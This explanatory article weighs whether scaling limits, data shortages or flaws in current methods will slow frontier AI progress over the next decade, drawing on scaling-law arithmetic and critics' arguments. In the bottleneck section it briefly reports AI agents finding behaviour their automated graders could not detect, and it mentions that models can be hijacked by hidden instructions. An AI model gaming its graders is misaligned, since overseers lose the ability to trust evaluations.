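# Will scientific and engineering limits slow AI progress over the next decade?

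## How new AI capabilities are produced and what could hold them back

Over the past decade, most advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have come from larger training runs, which use more chips and data to build bigger models. Whether capabilities can keep growing this way until about 2036 is disputed. Chips or data could run short, or the methods could stop producing gains. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically.

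The debate is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A bottleneck is an input or unsolved problem that limits the pace of progress even when everything else is plentiful. A plateau is a period of a year or more in which the best systems gain little or no capability.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. It learns its skills through training rather than being programmed with them by hand. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to make similar predictions more accurate.

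In the first stage, pretraining, the developer gathers text and other data from the internet, filters out duplicates and harmful material, and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large number of examples. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining therefore draws most heavily on chips, the electricity to run them, and data.

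The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the results, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scoring can be automatic in mathematics and coding, where answers can be checked against known results and programs can be run against tests. Much of the computing in this stage goes into running the model to produce attempts. Good tasks with trustworthy scores are often scarcer than computing power, and skilled people have to build them. Developers save some of this labour by using synthetic data, which models or simulations produce.

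A trained model's performance depends partly on how much arithmetic it uses to answer a question. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The arithmetic used to run a trained model is called inference compute, and the total used to train it is called training compute. Both are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Long reasoning needs no new data at the time of use, but it takes additional chip time and power for every question. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 improvements have increasingly come from post-training methods such as reinforcement learning and from extra compute at the time of use, although larger pretraining runs still help. So a shortage at one stage need not stop progress at the others.

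Developing a released model also takes many experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% went into the final runs behind released models. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. The rest of the spending paid for trial runs, synthetic data and models that were never released. Three companies are a small sample, and the estimates have wide error bars. But the estimated share is under a quarter at all three, which suggests that a developer with enough chips and power for one giant run would still need researchers with ideas and far more computing to find out which ideas work.

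Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates from press reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had total expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025, including about $4.1 billion for research computing and $2.7 billion for inference.

### The scaling law, with numbers

In pretraining, error falls along a regular curve as models and datasets grow. A formula that researchers fit to such a curve is a scaling law. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models at the company DeepMind and fitted this:

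L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, where the error for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters, roughly the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The term A/N^a is the extra error from limited model size, and B/D^b is the extra error from limited training data. A and B set how large those two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training compute is about 6 × N × D.

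To test its findings, the group trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size term is 0.0835 and the data term is 0.1632, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, or about 1.937. If compute grows tenfold and the increase is split evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.16. Two more such steps would bring the total increase in compute to a factor of 1,000.

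| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Fall from the row above | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | | 1.974 |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 | 1.921 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.036 | 1.863 |

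The last tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss half as much as the first and takes a hundred times as much additional arithmetic. Each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the remaining removable error (the part above E), so each reduction is smaller than the one before. A loss of 1.937 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, as a geometric average. The thousandfold run raises that to 17%, and a perfect predictor would reach 18%.

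The formula also shows how data can become a bottleneck. If the data stay at 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term stays at 0.1632, and adding chips can't bring the loss below about 1.853. The hundredfold run in the table has a lower loss than that because it uses more data.

These figures show the shape of the curve but are poor forecasts. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data and found that the published constants fit them badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. The last column uses the corrected constants, which change the levels, but the gains shrink in the same way. The original experiments also stopped at models of about 16 billion parameters, far below most of the table. Tests in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) show that the formula fits its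 own data well but predicts worse the further one extrapolates in compute. Developers also do not always aim for the lowest loss per unit of training compute. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), many train small models on far more than the law's optimum of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run.

### Why lower error need not mean steady gains in ability

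Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular skill. If a task takes twenty steps and every one must be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 12% of attempts. At 95% it succeeds in 36% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%. Smooth progress on each step therefore produces a sudden jump on the whole task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some capabilities are hard to predict because performance looks the same across smaller scales.

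The link between pretraining loss and capability can also fail in other ways. In the tests behind *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance fell as models grew, changed direction, showed no trend or was very noisy. The overview *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more reassuring, reporting that pretraining loss does correspond to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same. But developers change their data between generations, and RL adds skills after pretraining. A flattening loss curve is therefore weak evidence that useful abilities are about to level off, and a particular ability may not appear even if loss keeps falling.

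### Effective compute and two yardsticks

Better methods can substitute for more compute. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and it outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tests. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer uses ten times the compute, and new methods need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute grows thirtyfold. Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing models that perform alike but took different amounts of compute to train, so the estimate depends on how they measure performance.

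One such measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation non-profit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then runs the model about eight times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should therefore fail about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

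The time horizon is easy to over-interpret. METR (2026) gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, wider for recent models, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

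The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more ground. It combines many benchmarks (41 in Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index) into one score per model, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the model behind it:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all three together from the scores. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The units are arbitrary because Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between values are meaningful. When the index launched, Epoch found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its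 own field, and a model tuned to popular benchmarks can get an ECI that overstates its capability.

### Four outcomes that people call a wall

Predictions that AI will "hit a wall" can describe very different futures. If the time horizon of the best models has been doubling every six months, a halt would mean that next year's best models can do no more than this year's.

If growth slowed, the horizon might double every twelve months instead of every six. That would be a substantial slowdown but not a halt, because the horizon would still grow about a thousandfold in ten years, compared with about a millionfold at the old rate.

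Progress can also stay steady while becoming more expensive. For example, the horizon could keep doubling every six months while each doubling costs three times as much as the one before. Users would not notice a change until developers could no longer pay for the next doubling. The scaling law already has this form, because each time removable error is cut by a given proportion, compute must grow by the same factor. Rising training costs therefore do not mean that progress has stopped, but they do make it depend on continued growth in spending.

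Finally, models may keep improving at only some skills. RL works best where a program can check the answer, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes models that remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. A single index can hide this difference, especially if most of its benchmarks test the skills that are improving.

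### Which limits count as technical

A limit is technical if it would hold back a developer that had legal permission, willing customers and the intention to continue. Technical limits include methods that stop improving, research that gets harder, and shortages of useful data, chips or electricity. Regulation, slow adoption and a decision to pause are not technical limits, even when they have the same effect on measured progress.

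Adoption is the easiest to set aside, because a company's failure to use a model is weak evidence of what the model can do. Pauses are harder to distinguish from a plateau, because if developers hold models back, public scores can stand still while capabilities inside the companies keep rising. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry in 2026. It also describes several models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released.

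Some limits on AI progress are partly technical and partly economic or political. A developer that earns too little from its products may be unable to buy more chips, so slow adoption can cause a shortage of compute. Electricity can be short because generators and power lines take years to build under any law, or for the political reason that a permit was refused.

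## The case that technical progress will not stall

The argument that AI will keep improving assumes that several inputs grow at once and multiply each other's effect, that developers can partly make up for a shortage of one input with more of another, and that they got past earlier obstacles by adding new stages to training. It also assumes that no known physical limit will be reached in the next few years, and that money and talent move to whatever is holding progress back. If all this is true, a failure in one input would slow progress without stopping it.

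In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) give the numbers behind this case. They examine how AI might develop after it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would outperform large organisations of human experts in virtually every field. The researchers conclude that nobody can rule out further acceleration, but they do not forecast that progress will continue, and they think current methods could just as well reach their limits by the end of the decade.

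### Growth factors that multiply

The calculation uses three growth rates. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade. Algorithmic efficiency has improved about 3 times a year. A developer that spends 2.5 times as much on chips that do 1.5 times as much per dollar gets 3.75 times the computation, which is close to the observed growth of about 4 times a year in the largest training runs. Better algorithms then multiply that by three:

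1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Effective compute therefore grows about 11 times a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10.

Progress would continue even if investment couldn't keep growing 2.5 times a year. If spending stays flat, developers still buy better chips and find better algorithms each year, so the yearly factor is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5.

| Years from now | Effective compute if investment keeps growing | Effective compute if investment stays flat | Ratio |
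|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 times today's | 4.5 times today's | 2.5 |
| 2 | 127 | 20 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 91 | 16 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 410 | 39 |
| 5 | 180,000 | 1,800 | 98 |

If investment stayed flat, better hardware and algorithms would still produce 1,800-fold growth over five years. That is almost 100 times less than the 180,000-fold growth expected with rising investment, but the flat path would reach the same level after eight years. Spending would have to fall by 78% every year to cancel the gains from hardware and algorithms.

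Even if investment stayed flat, today's AI abilities would also become cheap. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, at a cautious fourfold fall in cost each year, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Cheaper computing lets a developer run many more copies of a model on one problem, although it does not end a plateau by itself.

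The algorithmic factor is the least certain of the three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at 2 to 6 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, all between about 3 and 4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for 10 or more, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests it might be 60. MIRI's figure measures how quickly the lowest cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls. This reflects how fast others can catch up with an old frontier, which may differ from the pace at which algorithms advance the frontier.

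Even the narrower range leads to very different amounts of effective compute after five years. If investment keeps growing, effective compute reaches about 24,000 times today's level with a factor of 2 and 5.8 million times with a factor of 6. That difference is larger than the one between growing and flat investment.

Improvements also may not multiply when combined. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed design improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute relative to an LSTM, an older type of network, but all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction. This doesn't undermine the factor of 3, which researchers measured as a total, but it does mean that multiplying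 the claimed gains of promising new techniques isn't a reliable way to estimate their combined effect. The models in these tests were tiny, with at most 29 million parameters.

The same group infers that most past efficiency gains depended on growing compute. If so, the flat path in the table is too optimistic. If flat spending lowered the algorithmic factor from 3 to 2, growth over five years would be about 240-fold instead of 1,800-fold.

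### When one input runs short

Hardware and algorithms substitute for each other by the definition of effective compute. The harder cases are data and researchers.

Compute can partly replace data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, used larger models with stronger safeguards against memorisation, and combined several separately trained models. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, these methods would match the standard recipe with 5.17 times as much data. The training set was 7,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, but they predict from fitted curves that the saving would persist with larger datasets.

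Datasets for general-purpose models have recently grown by a factor of 2.7 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned. At that pace, a fivefold saving would cover about 20 months of growth. Repeating the data for up to four passes is nearly as good as using new data, but the gains fade quickly after that, according to results cited in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026).

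The elasticity of substitution is the usual measure of how well researchers and compute can replace each other. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits output, and at zero, adding researchers without adding compute has no effect. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from how their ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages, using 27 company-years of data between 2014 and 2024.

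The two ways of measuring compute gave opposite results. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58 when counting raw compute, which makes them strong substitutes, but about zero when counting the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. The estimates differ because a unit of compute has become much cheaper relative to wages, but frontier models have grown so much that an experiment close to their size has become more expensive.

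I̶t is hard to choose between these results.

Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI, that it equalled a third of training compute at every company in every year. That assumption in effect fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, which makes the near-zero result shaky. But adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the answer, which should not have happened if the raw-compute version were right.

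The evidence for substitution covers modest shortages over a year or two. Nobody has shown that substitution still works when one input stops growing and the others grow a thousandfold.

### From effective compute to ability

Effective compute is an input, so 180,000 times as much of it does not necessarily make a model 180,000 times as capable. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, exponential growth in effective compute produces linear progress, but if ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues consider both outcomes possible, along with anything in between.

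They also reject the idea that raw computing power is enough. Even with more compute, brute-force search fails on virtually every problem of realistic size, including chess. Strong chess programs examine only a small part of the possible games because they have good ways to choose which moves to examine. More compute helps most when someone has already found a method that can use it.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how training compute relates to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that ten times the training compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score (the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers).

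The same slope gives a rough estimate of how much the two investment paths would differ. Take a test on which today's best model scores 10%, which is a log-odds of −2.20. Growth of 180,000 times is 5.26 tenfold steps, which add 4.15 to the log-odds and bring the score to 88%. Growth of 1,800 times is 3.27 steps, which add 2.58 and bring it to 60%. The model improves greatly on both paths, but the hundredfold difference in effective compute separates a very good score from a middling one. These estimates depend on the slope holding far outside the data and carrying over to other tests, which nobody has established. Mertens and colleagues also calculate compute from parameters and training tokens, which leaves out the computation used for long reasoning.

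The study supports the premise that more compute makes models more capable, since compute accounts for 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. But that leaves a small role for algorithms, which would have to contribute more if investment stopped growing. Shared algorithmic progress was worth a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3 a year, while the compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold. The 5,000-fold figure is probably inflated, because the top model of the first period in the study's data is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 months earlier.

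Falling prices also suggest that technical progress will continue. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but that much of the progress on hard benchmarks came from models that cost more to run.

### Past obstacles and the bitter lesson

The historical premise comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation work best in the end, by a large margin. He found that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their systems, which helped at first and was satisfying to do. Later, the gains levelled off and the approach even held back progress, and the breakthrough came from the opposite approach of scaling up computation through search and learning.

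His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program in a human understanding of the game. In Go, programmers spent years trying to use human knowledge of the game to avoid search, but this proved useless once others applied search and learning at scale. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Vision researchers once programmed their systems to look for edges and simple shapes, but later switched to neural networks that learn what to look for.

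On this view, an apparent limit on progress is usually the limit of one method, and a more general method that can use more compute gets past it. Recent language models fit this pattern. Before late 2024, spending more inference compute on a question was mostly an inefficient way to get a better answer. Reinforcement learning made it far more effective, and Epoch AI notes that many researchers had predicted the need for something like this. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the training stages after general pretraining have begun to match and overtake it in compute use. Developers added these stages to pretraining rather than abandoning it.

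This record gives some reason to expect that the next obstacle will be overcome, but less than it seems to, and little indication of when. By Sutton's own account, success in Go came 20 years after success in chess, so a field can plateau for many years and still confirm the bitter lesson. His explanation also depends on computation getting cheaper at an exponential rate. If that trend is in doubt, the lesson gives no independent reason to expect progress to continue.

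Some obstacles remain unsolved. Models still invent facts, and attackers can still hijack them with instructions hidden in a text. Continual learning (lasting learning after training has ended) is also an open problem. Genewein and colleagues say that the known flaws have eased to some degree with each generation of models, but that it is unclear whether this will continue. Epoch AI, which leans towards expecting continued progress, concedes that algorithmic breakthroughs in areas where AI struggles are inherently hard to predict.

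Sutton's essay can also be used to argue against current models. He wanted systems that can make discoveries as people do, not systems that contain what people have already discovered. A model pretrained on human writing looks rather like the second kind. The dispute over what current methods lack is partly about whether reinforcement learning changes that.

### Limits and incentives in the next few years

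Epoch AI examined compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, and found no single compelling reason for current trends to break before 2030. It found little public evidence that scaling laws had failed, and as of 2025 the largest models' benchmark scores were broadly in line with their compute. Epoch accepts that scaling is getting harder, because each step takes more money, power and chips.

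Most of this evidence stops at 2030, but the question extends to 2036. Epoch's own figures suggest that growth in training compute will be harder to sustain in the later years. Epoch estimates that one frontier training run occupies about 2.5% of the installed capacity of leading AI chips. Training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, while installed capacity grows by a factor of only 2.3. If both rates continued, a single run would need all of those chips at some point between about 2030 and 2032. Longer runs could delay that date somewhat, but the compute used in a run cannot grow faster than the total stock of chips indefinitely.

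The multiplication above gives a lower result if it uses the slower growth of installed capacity. With 2.3 in place of the 3.75 from hardware and investment together, effective compute across the whole industry grows about 7-fold a year, or 16,000-fold in five years.

The last premise is that when an input becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives companies and researchers more reason to produce it or find a way around it. Epoch expects specialist data to become more valuable as models improve, and revenue at AI developers was roughly tripling each year when it wrote. Developers have already shown they can move resources quickly by shifting computing from pretraining to later stages. But some responses to scarcity take longer than others. A company can reassign its chips in hours, according to Genewein and colleagues, while training more human researchers takes years, and no amount of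 money can guarantee that researchers will have a particular idea by a given date.

### Seven bottlenecks and their counters

Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks that could slow progress from AGI to ASI, and for each they suggest something that might counter it. Most of these bottlenecks could also slow progress toward AGI.

| Bottleneck | What could go wrong | What could counter it |
|---|---|---|
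| Data wall | Good training data does not grow fast enough | Synthetic data, simulations, self-play and reinforcement learning; methods that need less data |
| Economic and natural resources | Money, chips, energy and sites cannot keep up with scaling | Revenue from AI products, greater efficiency, large-scale construction |
| Insufficient neural paradigm | Large pretrained networks cannot reach AGI, even with later training stages and tools | Extensions of current methods or replacements for them, perhaps with help from AI |
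| Harder research | Each advance takes more money, compute or searching | AI systems that choose better experiments and cost less to run |
| Abstraction barrier | Models trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Large groups of AI systems; learning through interaction |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can score general ability quickly and reliably beyond human level | AI systems that create tests and assist human graders |
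| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public backlash lead to limits on development | Economic and political pressure, and competition between countries |

The answers to these objections vary in strength. Developers already use synthetic tasks for reinforcement learning on a large scale, so the answer to the shortage of training data is at least partly in place. The answer to the evaluation problem is much weaker. AI can produce more tests, but Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to make them general enough or how to ensure safety along the way. They also point to groups of AI agents that repeatedly found behaviour their automated graders could not detect. A deliberate slowdown is not a technical limit, and competition between countries does not solve the problems that would prompt one.

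The table has no separate row for data movement, which is also an engineering constraint. Chips in a large cluster must exchange data with memory and with each other, and as models grow, this traffic can take more time than the arithmetic. Adding chips then brings diminishing returns unless memory and connections also improve. Calculations based only on arithmetic per dollar leave out this limit.

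Genewein and colleagues call the significance of each bottleneck an open research question. They claim that each bottleneck has a plausible counter, but not that the counters will work. With seven bottlenecks, this claim is weaker than it may appear. If each counter had a 90% chance of working in time, and the chances were independent, all seven would work only 48% of the time. A single failure might slow progress without halting it, since several inputs would still be growing.

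However, the chances are not independent, because at least five of the counters rely on more computing or on help from AI systems. Plentiful compute and AI systems capable of doing research would ease the data wall, the difficulty of research and the evaluation problem together, and a shortage of compute would worsen all three.

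## The case that current methods lack something essential

More computing power helps only if current methods can use it to produce the abilities AI lacks. Four well-known researchers doubt that these methods can. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks predicting text cannot teach a model how the physical world works. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks models carry over too little of what they learn from one task to another. Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* supports the case for scaling, thinks imitating people is the wrong way to learn. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks fail on cases unlike their training data.

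LeCun, Sutskever and Sutton have each founded a company to build an alternative, so they gain if investors believe them. The Obsolete Newsletter made this point about Sutskever in November 2024 and added that executives at the large AI developers have the opposite incentive.

### LeCun: text and the physical world

LeCun's best-known argument compares a model's training text with what a small child sees. He gave one version in 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, from Economist Writing Every Day, quotes a newer one. In both, he assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.

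| | 2024 version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 10^14 bytes |
| Time a person would need to read it | 170,000 years | 400,000 years |
| Data through the optic nerve | 20 million bytes a second | 1 million bytes a second |
| What the child has seen | 1.2 × 10^15 bytes | 5.8 × 10^13 bytes |
| Child's data divided by the model's | 58 | 0.6 |

In the 2024 version of LeCun's comparison, the child received far more data than the model. The newer version rounds the child's figure up to 10^14 bytes, which makes the two equal. The gap disappeared mainly because he lowered one assumption twentyfold, so the comparison is weak evidence that models receive too little data. Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text condenses what people found worth writing down. People blind from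 birth receive none of this visual data and still learn to reason.

LeCun also argues that models that produce text one token at a time lack, in principle, a world model with which to predict what their actions will do. An animal or a machine has to make such predictions to act well. *Agentic Large Language Models* traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out alternatives on it. Five years later, Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked.

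Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, disagrees. In a 2023 statement reprinted in *Beyond World Models* (2025), he cites Othello-GPT, a network that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal record of the board, which it had never seen. This is evidence against the claim that learning to predict sequences can never produce a model of what generates them. But Othello has only 64 squares and a few fixed rules, so the result is weak evidence of how well text can teach a model about friction, weight or falling objects.

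LeCun's argument also addresses only text, but developers now train models on images, sound and video as well. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out that absorbing such data passively is still not hands-on experience. According to Genewein and colleagues, developers might add a robust world model to current systems, or one might emerge with further training.

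### Sutskever: weak generalisation

In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that models do very well on hard tests and then fail at basic things. For example, a model told to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when it fixes the second. He suspects that developers design reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, which raises scores more than usefulness. That would matter less if models could apply what they learn in one task to others, but he thinks they do this "dramatically worse than people".

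Sutskever compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, though he says models are a more extreme case. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career.

Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning than current AI systems do, and that a machine could probably copy it. His evidence is that people learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He accepts that evolution may explain why people seem to need little data to learn to see and move, since those skills mattered to human ancestors for a very long time. He has ideas about how human learning works but would not discuss them in detail, so outsiders cannot judge them. He also concedes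 that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to copy.

AI can keep progressing despite weak generalisation if developers can build practice tasks for each skill. A person who needed 10,000 hours for every skill would never learn many, but a developer can pay for the practice once and copy the result to every user. Weak generalisation then only makes each skill more expensive, by a factor of 100 using the analogy's numbers. It limits progress when nobody can build good tasks, for example because the work takes months or has no clear right answer.

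Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked the low risk of scaling, because they knew that more data and computing would produce a better model. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, so the field is returning to research, "just with big computers".

### Sutton: imitation and experience

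Sutton objects to what language models learn from, as he explained to Patel in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025). An agent that learns from experience acts, sees what happens and adjusts. Its knowledge consists of predictions about what leads to what, which it can check against events. Pretraining instead supplies examples of what people wrote, which Sutton says teaches a model to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. Pretraining also gives the model no goal, so there is no standard by which one answer is better than another.

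Patel objected that a model will predict how a user will respond if asked. Sutton replied that the model will not change when the prediction turns out to be wrong. Patel then cited reinforcement learning, arguing that a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad apparently did have the goal of solving problems. Sutton agreed that such a system can have a goal, but said that mathematics is a special case because a program can compute what follows from a step in a proof, while an agent has to learn what follows from an action in the physical world.

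Sutton's complaint about goals therefore applies to pretraining, but much less to the reinforcement learning that developers have since added. His complaint that models stop learning once they are released still applies, because interactions with users do not normally change a model's weights.

Genewein and colleagues describe a more specific problem with imitation, which they call self-delusion. Suppose a model learns from medical records in which doctors prescribe antibiotics after seeing a positive test, but the records omit the test. The model learns that a prescription is a sign of infection. If it then guesses at a prescription, it may treat its own guess as evidence that the patient is infected. More records of the same kind would not correct this, but feedback on the results of its own prescriptions could.

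In 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed extended the argument in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world contains many agents as complex as any one agent, so no agent can model all of it. Every agent has to rely on rough approximations and revise them as its circumstances change. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because any simulation is tiny compared with the world. When the interviewer mentioned self-driving cars that had trained mostly in simulation, Javed answered that engineers had to keep finding and fixing the simulator's errors. He thus conceded that the approach can work and objected instead to how much human labour it takes.

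Patel replied to Sutton in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He argued that imitation learning and reinforcement learning belong on one continuum, since predicting a token is reinforcement learning with an episode one token long. He also compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was still useful for getting started. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors along the lines Sutton proposes.

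Sutton accepts that a system could, in principle, start from human knowledge and then learn from experience. He objects to this approach because, in his reading of AI's history, researchers who start with human knowledge get locked into relying on it. That is a prediction about how researchers will behave, and developers' rapid move into reinforcement learning is some evidence against it.

### Marcus: cases outside the training data

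Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks handle new cases only when they resemble the training data. In a small experiment from 1998, he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. A person would infer the rule "repeat the input". The network learned that the last digit is always 0, so when it was given 1111, it output 1110.

In March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, Gary Marcus coined the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall". He favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols that apply the same way in every case.

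Developers can work around this problem by adding the missing cases to the training data, just as adding a few odd numbers would have fixed the failure in the experiment. They can also let a model write and run a program for the parts that need exact rules. A model that does this is roughly the kind of hybrid Marcus recommends, so his diagnosis may have been right even though the wall did not appear when he expected it. Neither approach helps with a problem so new that nobody has examples of it or knows which program to write.

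### The abstraction barrier

Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, hypothesizes that AI models face an "abstraction barrier." Models learn mainly from text, in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. They may become very good at combining these concepts but remain unable to form new ones from raw observation.

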